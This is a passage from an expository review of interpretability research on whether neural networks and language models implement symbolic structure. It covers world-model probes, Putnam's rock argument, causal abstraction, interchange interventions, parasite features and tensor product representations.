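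| Training data | Next turn legal | Intersection readable from activations | Equivalent histories merged | Distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The model trained on random walks separated different states almost perfectly but merged equivalent histories only half the time. When the test looked only one turn ahead, the same model scored 100% on merging. A readable state label also isn't enough to show that a network follows a finite-state machine. The current intersection could be read from the activations in over 90% of examples, yet the models often treated two routes to the same place differently.

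The low scores in the last column could also result from training on shortest routes. A model trained this way is likely to give a low probability to a turn that is legal but wasteful, so it may reject the turn even if it tracks its location correctly. This matters less for merging, since the sensible turns are the same for both routes.

Detours give separate evidence that the maps were faulty. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The model trained on routes with traffic produced valid routes 96% of the time without detours, 64% when 1% of turns were detours, and 4% when 10% were. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes at least half the time when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

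Training data made an even larger difference in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. When two openings led to the same board, the first model almost never treated them as equivalent, while the second did so 98% of the time. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's own, the first finished 5% of its games without an illegal move and the second finished 97%. Both had passed the earlier test of legal next moves. A transformer can therefore learn something very close to the correct machine for a complicated game, but good performance on ordinary games doesn't show that it has.

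The researchers also gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues the same way for both sets only 21% of the time. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the language models of 2026.

### When the state is a probability

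In all of these tasks, the history determines the correct state exactly. In other tasks, it often only makes some states more likely than others. For example, a source might repeatedly produce a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who starts watching at a random moment gives each state a probability of one third.

The observer then sees a 1. Either the source has just produced its fixed 1 and a random digit comes next, or it has just produced a random digit and a 0 comes next. The first is twice as likely, because a random digit is a 1 only half the time, so the probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. After each new digit, the observer multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that that state would produce the digit, moves each result to the state that follows, and rescales the results so that they add up to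 1.

The merging rule applies here too, but two histories can be merged only if every continuation has the same probability after both. After 10 and after 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But 00 follows 01 half the time and never follows 10, so an ideal predictor has to distinguish the two histories.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol encodes belief states. A belief state is a full set of probabilities over the hidden states of the source that generates the symbols. One of their sources, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Its belief states can be drawn as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the source is in a particular hidden state. There are infinitely many of these points, and they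 form a fractal.

The researchers trained a small transformer on this source and fitted a linear function from its 64 activations to the correct probabilities. The function's outputs formed the fractal. It emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the function on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the outputs collapsed towards the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone hadn't produced the fractal.

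A second source produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states closely (*R*² = 0.95), but differences between next-bit predictions much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). The transformer thus distinguished histories that give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits, as the merging rule requires. The full arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

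The best predictor of the second source has 36 belief states, so it is still a finite-state machine. The best predictor of Mess3 is not, although Mess3 has only three states. Its current probabilities and the next symbol determine its next probabilities, so the belief state is a closed description. But the belief state varies by degrees, like the overlaps in a Hopfield network, so labels such as "probably in state 1" would describe it only approximately.

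Shai and colleagues showed that the probabilities are present in the activations. They did not run the causal tests needed to show whether the network uses them or computes them by the updating rule above. Their sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They expect a complete set of probabilities for a board game or a natural language to need more dimensions than the transformer's vectors have. The network would then have to compress the belief states, and they leave open which distinctions it would keep.

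## How can one tell a real symbolic mapping from an arbitrary one?

If an alignment map may assign symbols in any way, almost any system fits almost any symbolic description. The philosopher Hilary Putnam went further, arguing in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, runs every finite-state machine. If he was right, we would learn nothing about a trained network by finding such a machine in it.

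### Putnam's rock

Putnam's example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. He argues that a rock's complete physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. The set *s*₁ contains all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ those in the second, and so on. The alignment map then labels *s*₁ as A, *s*₂ as B, and continues alternating.

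| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

For these seven minutes, the labels follow the machine's rule perfectly.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a machine's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. To implement the rule that A leads to B, the rock must move to a state labelled B whenever it is in a state labelled A, however it got there. But a gust of wind at 12:03 could have left it in a state with no label. If the machine also has a rule that C leads to D, the rock must have states that count as C and would lead to states that count as D, even if none of these states ever occurs.

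The difference is clearer when we consider inputs. Suppose a machine switches between A and B when it receives a 1 and stays where it is when it receives a 0. Starting from A, the inputs 1, 0, 1 take it through A, B, B, A. A clock goes through *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄ regardless of the inputs, so we can match this sequence by labeling *s*₁ and *s*₄ as A and the other two as B. But if the middle input had been 1, the machine would have returned to A while the clock still moved to *s*₃, which is labeled B, so the same labels would no longer match the machine's states.

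Chalmers himself found a gap in this reply. Suppose a system gives the same outputs as some machine and keeps a record of all its inputs. Each input history then leaves the system in a different state, which we can label with the state the machine would be in after the same history. These labels hold even for inputs that never occurred. Chalmers also adds a "dial", a part that stays wherever someone sets it, to supply states for the rest of the machine. In one of his examples, a simple machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. With a record and a dial, the simple machine counts as running the prime test.

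His solution was to require symbolic states to have parts, each located in its own physical region and able to vary independently of the others. A false implementation then has to copy the record of every part into every other part. With three parts, the implementation triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. He noted that the problem returns if each part may be an arbitrary function of the whole system, and left open how far one can relax the requirement of separate regions. This question is unavoidable for distributed networks because their variables usually share units.

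Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, still defended the weaker claim that any open system implements the trace of a single run over a limited time. Researchers can run an artificial network many times, restarting it, giving it a different input or changing any activation, to test what Chalmers's reply requires.

### What a linear probe can find

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict a concept, while leaving the network's weights unchanged. To look for grammatical number, for example, the researcher collects activation vectors for many sentences and adjusts the probe until its sum is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. The functions that recovered Manhattan intersections and belief states from transformers were linear probes.

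An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary copy of a language model that has one extra unit. The unit is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read gender from it perfectly, yet removing the unit would never change an output.

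Probes also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on BERT, a language model, predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative better than chance, even when all the model's weights were random. Random weights scramble the words but can leave them distinguishable, so the probe can learn which scrambled words tend to be positive. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, without correction for the number of comparisons, found "brain activity" related to the emotions in the pictures.

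### Swapping one variable in a sum

According to the theory of causal abstraction, a symbolic model correctly describes a network only if changing a variable in the model has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes the theory as an account of what it takes for any system to implement a computation. The theory extends the test of the two routes to the next symbol by requiring that the routes also agree after an experimenter intervenes.

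One hypothesis about networks that add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, is that they first compute *S* = *a* + *b* and then add *c*. For the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 4, 1), the correct sums are 6 and 9. If *S* takes its value from the source while *c* keeps its value from the base, the hypothesis predicts an output of 8 + 3 = 11.

Suppose a network has one hidden unit that holds *a* + *b* and another that holds *c*. To perform an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the source input and records the 8 in the unit for *a* + *b*. She then runs the base input, replaces that unit's 3 with the 8, and lets the network finish. It outputs 11, as predicted.

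Another network holds *a* in one unit and *b* + *c* in the other. It adds just as well, but replacing the value in the first unit gives 4 + 5 = 9, and replacing the value in the second gives 1 + 5 = 6. The hypothesis is false for this network, even though the network's ordinary outputs fit it perfectly. Interventions can therefore distinguish networks that reach the same answers in different ways.

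Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the symbolic prediction. For the network that holds *a* + *b*, it is 100%. If the researcher wrongly maps *S* to the unit that holds *a* in the other network, the output matches only when *b* is the same in both inputs. With random digits, this happens in 10% of pairs.

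### Searching for directions

A variable can be spread across several units. Suppose a third network has hidden activations *S* + 2*c* and 2*S* − *c*, and outputs three-fifths of the first plus one-fifth of the second. The base input gives activations of 9 and 3, and the source input gives 10 and 15. Swapping one activation at a time produces 6.6 or 8.4, not the 11 expected from combining the source's *S* with the base's *c*. But adding the first activation to twice the second always gives 5*S*, so *S* has its own direction in the space of activations. Changing *S* to 8 along this direction, with *c* still at 3, gives activations of 14 and 13, and the output is 11.

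*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such directions automatically:

1. The researcher chooses a symbolic model, a layer of the network, and how many directions each variable gets.
2. The program rotates the activation vectors for a base and a source input, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, and rotates the result back.
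3. The network continues from the altered vector, and the program compares its output with the symbolic prediction.
4. The program adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with other pairs. The network's weights stay fixed.

The method found perfect alignments for a task about whether objects were equal and another about whether one word's meaning entails another's. The entailment variable broke down into representations of the particular words, but the equality variable did not break down into representations of the objects. A variable that aligns perfectly with a relation can therefore be made up of representations of individual items. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn how many dimensions a variable needs.

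### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a very restricted alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
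- Every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is much the same as in Chalmers's example of a system that records its inputs. If no two inputs share an activation vector, the map can identify exactly which base and source inputs went into a swap. It can then send the mixed state to some vector that makes the network produce the output the algorithm would give. This means the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the final output. The theorem doesn't apply to the network that holds *a* and *b* + *c*, because that network gives (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) the same vector.

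Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable for real networks. They prove that randomly initialised transformers almost certainly keep inputs distinct, if activations are exact real numbers rather than the rounded ones computers use. Some networks can't produce every output in theory, though in practice language models seem able to. But the theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, and doesn't guarantee that any program can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting.

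They therefore tried to learn such maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. With a flexible nonlinear map, an algorithm that first checks each pair for equality reached over 80% interchange accuracy even on a network with random weights. In the trained network, rotations had given much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the variables. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. But accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that only copies the first object before computing the answer, probably because the map wasn't flexible enough.

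The other main task used Pythia, a family of language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names appears again and outputs the other. Only the larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem assumes that the model solves the task, but the maps succeeded even though these randomly initialised models did not.

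A perfect score from an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that a network implements an algorithm. But if we allow only linear maps, we could miss variables that a network uses, because some networks appear to encode information nonlinearly.

### Several explanations for one network

Even without flexible maps, a small network can have many apparently perfect explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "A or B, but not both". It had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively.

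They found 85 circuits, parts of the network that performed the task perfectly on their own. They then labeled each unit in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "A or B", that agreed with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent labelings, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two formulas for the function and searched for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps. This gave 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula.

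For example, a unit that adds A and B has an activation of 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible inputs. Counting everything above 0.5 as "on" makes it an "or" gate, while counting only values above 1.5 makes it an "and" gate. Kolen described much the same effect, but these two gates do not conflict, because both simplify a count of how many inputs are on. Some of the 45,543 explanations may be related in this way, but those that locate the same step in different units differ on what causes the output.

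When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Searches that started from a formula found exactly one mapping in fewer than 2% of the trained networks. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Language models are much larger and perform many more tasks, so we cannot use these trends to predict how many explanations they have.

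Non-uniqueness is a weaker problem than Putnam's. Chalmers accepted that most systems implement more than one machine and denied only that they implement every machine. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, close to Dennett's, that several explanations can be acceptable if each supports accurate prediction and control.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Allowing only linear maps is the simplest way to guard against arbitrary ones, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter et al.) shows that this isn't enough, because a linear map can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network.

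Suppose a language model has one number for gender, which is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and another for the verb, where a negative value leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". Both phrases are singular, so both have −1 for the verb. The model doesn't use gender to choose the verb. But suppose a map treats the sum of the two numbers as one variable and their difference, gender minus verb, as another. The sum is −3 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Copying the sum for "the woman" into the state for "the man", while keeping the difference there at −1, changes the gender number to 0 and the verb number to 1. The model now continues "the man" with "are", which makes it look as if feminine subjects take plural verbs.

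Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They found one for this nonsensical rule in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions.

They also studied a rule that researchers had seriously proposed. In 27 + 64, the final digits add up to 11, so a symbolic program carries 1 and gets 91. In 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If that 0 replaces the carry in 27 + 64, the program's answer becomes 81. Searches using rotations had not found a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. With a slightly more flexible map, they found one that controlled the answers as predicted.

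But removing the two dimensions from the activations reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use these dimensions, but not proof, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer. By contrast, when the researchers applied the same method to real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

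The carry result is a failure of one alignment, so the model may still represent a carry elsewhere or in another form. The result does show that high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a real symbolic mapping, even with linear maps.

### How well do the remedies work?

Restricting the map's complexity excludes the worst cases. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. They took this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps but could not justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen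 any vector. This limit should make parasites harder to build, because the general construction stretches one direction to reach the other. It would not exclude the example of "the man", which needs only a rotation.

New sentences are a good test of a map if they also contain new names. Sutter and colleagues found that maps for random language models worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, but had low accuracy when the test used entirely different names. A rule about which name appears again should apply to any names, so this failure suggests that the maps had memorised particular fillers. A parasite can still pass this test if its two directions work for every filler.

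Comparing a trained network with an untrained one catches results that come from the method rather than from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that, for probes, this comparison eliminates some false discoveries and makes other effects look much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only some layers or use a partly trained copy, depending on what they want to rule out. The paper calls the comparison a low bar. A parasite may pass it, because the direction that controls the verb can exist only in a network that has learned to produce verbs.

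Novel interventions come closest to Chalmers's original demand. Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers should study which maps are acceptable in connection with generalisation and prediction. For example, a map for *S* that was fitted by swapping *S* alone should also predict the result of swapping *S* and *c* together, each from a different source. However, interventions can create states that a network never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this concern. In the example of "the man", the swap produced a gender value of 0, which neither phrase produces. The network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

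These tests catch different errors, so a claim that a network implements a symbolic description should supply at least the following:

1. The symbolic model, the layer and the permitted type of map, all chosen before the search, along with the scores of simpler maps.
2. Interchange accuracy on new fillers, compared with the score for making no swap. In random two-digit sums, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry. Two sums therefore agree about the carry around half the time, and a perfect adder would score about 50% without any intervention.
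3. Results of the same procedure on untrained copies of the network and on a deliberately absurd rule, such as one that makes verbs agree with gender.
4. Evidence that the network relies on the variable in ordinary use. If removing it erases the carry, the network should get 27 + 64 wrong, typically by answering 81, and still get 18 + 11 right.
5. A correct prediction about a kind of intervention that played no part in fitting the map, preferably one for which rival symbolic models predict different outputs.

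## Do language models encode and process symbolic structure?

Smolensky showed that an activation vector can hold the parts of a sentence, but he chose the vectors himself. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues tested whether networks learn the same kind of encoding through ordinary training. They examined what the networks' states contain, but not how the networks compute those states. Other researchers have traced the steps language models take, which look symbolic when the models apply abstract rules but not when they do arithmetic.

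### Replacing an encoder with a formula

Consider a network that reverses lists of letters, turning QMZ into ZMQ. Its encoder reads the list and produces a single vector of 64 numbers. Its decoder receives only this vector and writes the answer. The method that McCoy and colleagues used, called DISCOVER, replaces the encoder with a tensor product representation (TPR):

1. The researcher chooses the fillers and roles, such as the letters of QMZ and their positions from left to right.
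2. A program gives every filler and role a vector, builds the TPR of each list, and turns it into 64 numbers with a linear transformation.
3. The program adjusts all these values until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's own vectors.
4. The researcher gives the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists and counts how often the whole answer is correct.

If *f*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the vectors for the *i*th filler and its role, the formula is

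$$W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

The matrix *W* and the constant vector *b* let the formula fit a network that uses the same structure as a TPR but with the axes rotated or stretched. The formula still can't fit every possible set of vectors. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for QMZ minus the one for QS plus the one for VS must equal the vector for VMZ, whatever the fitted values are.

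DISCOVER dates from 2019, when McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky applied it to recurrent networks. In 2020 Soulos and colleagues used its fitted vectors to edit a network's states, and used a program to identify the roles. The 2026 study extended the method to more types of network and to large language models.

The study began with four types of small network: a feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer. An ordinary transformer keeps one vector per letter, so it may never need to combine several letters in one vector. The bottleneck version passes only one vector to the decoder. Each network learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. Interleaving turns QMZVR into QRMVZ. The researchers trained ten networks of each type on each task and fitted five sets of roles to each network, for a total of 600 fits.

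| Roles | Role of M in QMZC | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| None | present | 1 |

With bidirectional roles, the mean accuracy was above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 0.973 in the twelfth, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists. Giving every letter the same role always produced a poor fit, so the vectors encode the order of the letters as well as their identity. The neighbour roles did worse than the bidirectional ones in every case, although they gave the program many more values to adjust.

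However, a good fit doesn't identify the simplest structure. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would also fit a network that used only left-to-right positions. McCoy and colleagues point this out but do not try to simplify their formulas, because they wanted to know whether some TPR fits, not which one the network uses.

The structure also depends on the task. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't require knowing their original order, the fit without positions worked reasonably well. Even the best roles fitted some of these networks less closely, with a mean accuracy of 0.871 for the ordinary transformer.

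### What a full stop encodes

A language model keeps a vector for each token at each layer, rather than a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the full stop's vector might encode the sentence before it, because the full stop is the first position with access to the whole sentence. They tested seven open models, from GPT-2-XL (2019) to Gemma-3-27b (2025), and trained a decoder for each to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector alone.

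For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders made no mistakes. They typically reconstructed over 85% of lists of three to five nouns and over 50% of more complex sentences, where one wrong word counted as a failure. The researchers then replaced the vectors with TPRs. The decoders still made no mistakes on the simple sentences when the roles were subject, verb and object, and they did about as well as before on the lists when the roles were bidirectional.

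In the complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained new decoders to produce a parse of the sentence instead of its words. The full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order, from which a decoder can derive the grammar.

These decoders were new networks, so their success doesn't show that the language model itself uses its vectors in this way. Probes can succeed even on networks with random weights, so a comparison with untrained language models would be useful, but the study doesn't report one.

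### Replacing every vector in a problem

The next experiment let a language model do its own decoding. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks in four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** working out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises.
- **Code:** predicting the result of a short Python program that manipulates lists.
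- **Language:** making a sentence passive, changing its tense, or turning it into a question.

At all 25 layers, they replaced the vectors of all tokens that varied from problem to problem and of the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. The model then had to write its answer from the replacement vectors.

The best roles were based on the assumption that each token's vector also encodes every earlier token. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would encode "the", "spy" and "helped". The role of "spy" in this vector combines the word's own position, "subject noun", with the vector's position, "verb". The roles also depended on the task. In code, for example, a letter's role might be "second element of the list *x*".

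With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal level on all six tasks, with the largest drop in arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 76% on the logic task and at least 94% on the others. Roles that limited each vector to its own token did worse, so the vectors combine several pieces of information. On the language tasks, roles based on word order did almost as well as the grammatical ones, so this experiment is rather weak evidence for grammatical structure.

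### Moving an adjective inside the model

Better evidence comes from edits that replace one binding with another. To change "spy" to "astronaut", for example, the researchers subtracted the binding for "spy" from the vector of every token from "spy" onwards and added the corresponding binding for "astronaut". They could also keep a word and change its role, so that the model would treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones.

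| Edit to GPT-OSS's vectors | Model answers as if the input had changed |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an expression | 97.8% |
| Change a letter in a list in a program | 99% |
| Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to the other | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
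| Average over all 31 types of edit | 90.3% |

Most of the edits in the table did better than the overall average, so some of the other types must have done worse.

An edit that moves an adjective could work by changing only the adjective's position in the word order. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both sentences, moving "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth. But "librarian" is the object of the verb in the first sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the second. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other.

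Edits made for the right structure succeeded at least 94% of the time, while edits borrowed from the other sentence usually failed. Borrowed edits almost always failed when the sentences contained prepositional phrases, but some worked up to 61% of the time when the sentences contained relative clauses. The model is therefore sensitive to grammatical structure, but its encoding does not completely separate structure from word order.

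The model also stores words and their positions differently. When the researchers edited only a word's own vectors, changing the word usually worked almost as well as it did without this restriction, but moving it worked much less well. The word's identity is thus stored mostly at its own token, while information about structure is also spread over later tokens.

### Combinations the formula has not met

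All these results could also come from a network that has a separate, unrelated vector for each combination of word and role, such as "cats as subject" or "cats as object", and adds these vectors together. This code would preserve order and allow edits, but it wouldn't build "cats as subject" from a general vector for "cats" and a general vector for "subject".

To rule this out, the researchers withheld some combinations while fitting the formula. For example, the fit might include C in every position except the third. The formula should still predict the network's vectors for lists with C in third place if the network combines letters and positions in a regular way, but not if every combination has an unrelated vector.

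They checked this reasoning on two artificial encoders, one built as a TPR and one that assigned a random vector to each combination. DISCOVER fitted both very well when its training data included every combination. When some combinations were new, it succeeded only on the TPR. A good fit to combinations seen in training is therefore not enough to show that a network has reusable parts.

Even without such parts, randomly assigning the leftover fillers to the leftover positions would sometimes give the right answer. The chance of getting them all right is 1/2 for two new combinations, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. Nearly all the small networks did much better than chance, except the ordinary transformer that interleaved letters. Results for the full stops in the seven language models were also much better than chance, apart from the first layer in some cases.

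GPT-OSS passed the test on five of its six tasks but failed on arithmetic. When the researchers tuned the method on examples with two new combinations, accuracy was 94% in logic and 100% in code and all three language tasks. In arithmetic it was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They note that noise can cause such failures. There are also only ten digits, so withholding three from each position leaves few examples for learning a general pattern. Still, the evidence for reusable parts is missing in arithmetic, even though the method fit familiar combinations well and the edits worked well.

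The success on the other tasks also doesn't mean that the networks themselves can handle new combinations, because the researchers withheld combinations only from the formula, and the networks' training data included them. In earlier experiments by Kim and Linzen, networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give a network's vectors a regular structure only for the combinations in the training data. If so, a network could have the structured states that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded without the processes they also demanded.

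### One structure behind several methods

Researchers also find information in activation vectors with other methods, such as linear probes and interchange interventions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, asked why these methods work as often as they do. They showed that several of the methods can be derived by assuming that the vectors are TPRs, then built a version of each from a fitted TPR and compared it with the standard version.

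The easiest to explain is the vector analogy, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". For lists of numbers, the corresponding calculation is

$$\langle 2,1,7\rangle - \langle 3,1,0\rangle + \langle 3,5,0\rangle \approx \langle 2,5,7\rangle$$

In a TPR, the last two lists on the left differ only in what fills the second role, so combining them replaces 1 with 5 in that role. In the recurrent networks Zhang and McCoy trained, the correct list was the closest match 99.2% of the time. Analogies built from the fitted TPR did at least as well as the standard ones.

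A linear probe corresponds to unbinding, the operation that recovers the filler of a role, so probes for the subject and the object can use the same noun vectors and differ only in the role they unbind. Zhang and McCoy built probes this way and found them about as accurate as trained probes. In recurrent networks, both kinds were less accurate at the same positions.

Sparse autoencoders break activation vectors down into a small number of active features from a large vocabulary. A tensor product representation (TPR) suggests one feature for each combination of filler and role, such as "actor as subject". Autoencoders built from these combinations accounted for an average of 96% of the variation in the vectors. Trained autoencoders accounted for slightly more, perhaps because the TPR treats each combination as either present or absent.

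The last method, activation patching, is a form of interchange intervention that copies activations from one prompt into the model's run on another. For example, a language model might have to complete "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the". If the copied activations come from a prompt about a linguist, the model should answer "linguist" instead of "actor". Zhang and McCoy used the TPR to calculate the difference between the two prompts' activations, instead of running the model on both. Across all layers and positions, the effects of the calculated and standard patches had a correlation above 0.999 in each of three language models.

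Most of this evidence doesn't favour TPRs over a code with a separate vector for each combination. In the analogy above, for example, the unwanted terms cancel under either code. The probes are more informative, because they reuse each filler's vector across positions, and in a further exploratory test the fitted formula worked for combinations left out of the fit. But all the sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", so the results don't show that the same structure would explain these methods on ordinary text.

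### Abstract rules as three steps

These results leave open how a model processes its vectors. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied this for one simple task in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. For instance, after "dog cup dog" and "tree pen tree", which follow the pattern ABA, the model should complete "car hat" with "car". After examples of ABB, it should answer "hat". The researchers chose the tokens at random, so knowing which words usually go together would not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

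They proposed that it does this in three steps, each carried out by a group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from one position to another:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the first two. They pass on where the matching word is, but not which word it is. "Dog" and "tree" in the examples above thus get the same code, which stands for A.
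2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads look at the codes in the completed examples and predict that the next one will be A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays the part of A in the incomplete example, which is "car".

A programmer would recognise the last step as looking up the value of a variable.

To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues used pairs of examples such as "dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog". The third word is "dog" in both, but it stands for A in the first and B in the second. Copying a head's output from one prompt to the other should shift the model towards the answer for the other rule if the head encodes the symbol, but have no effect if it encodes only the word. The shift occurred when they copied outputs from heads in early layers at the third word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval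 heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the words in the incomplete example. Copying outputs then had an effect in later layers.

The heads also attended to the earlier positions that the proposal predicts, and the first two groups produced similar outputs for the same symbol even when the words differed. After further experiments, the researchers concluded that the three steps are necessary and sufficient for the task.

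This is direct evidence of processing that follows a symbolic description, because the steps work on variables and apply to arbitrary words. But these tests measured how far the copied activations shifted the model's preference between two answers, not what share of the model's answers, including its mistakes, the three steps would predict. The task also has only two rules, and a model that solves it this way may process other tasks differently.

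### When training produces a symbol

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task to find out when such mechanisms develop. Their transformers also formed symbol abstraction heads, but instead of using induction and retrieval heads, they stored the two words of the incomplete example in separate sets of directions. If the rule was ABA, they then rotated these directions so that the correct word ended up where the output layer would read it. The symbolic description "work out the rule, then apply it to the new words" thus fits two different mechanisms.

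To measure how far a network relied on the symbol, they calculated its average activations at the third word for ABA and for ABB, then subtracted one average and added the other. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network switched to the other rule's answer.

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
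| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 tokens or more | near 100% |
| Every token can be A or B | 98% |
| Each token is always A or always B | near 0% |

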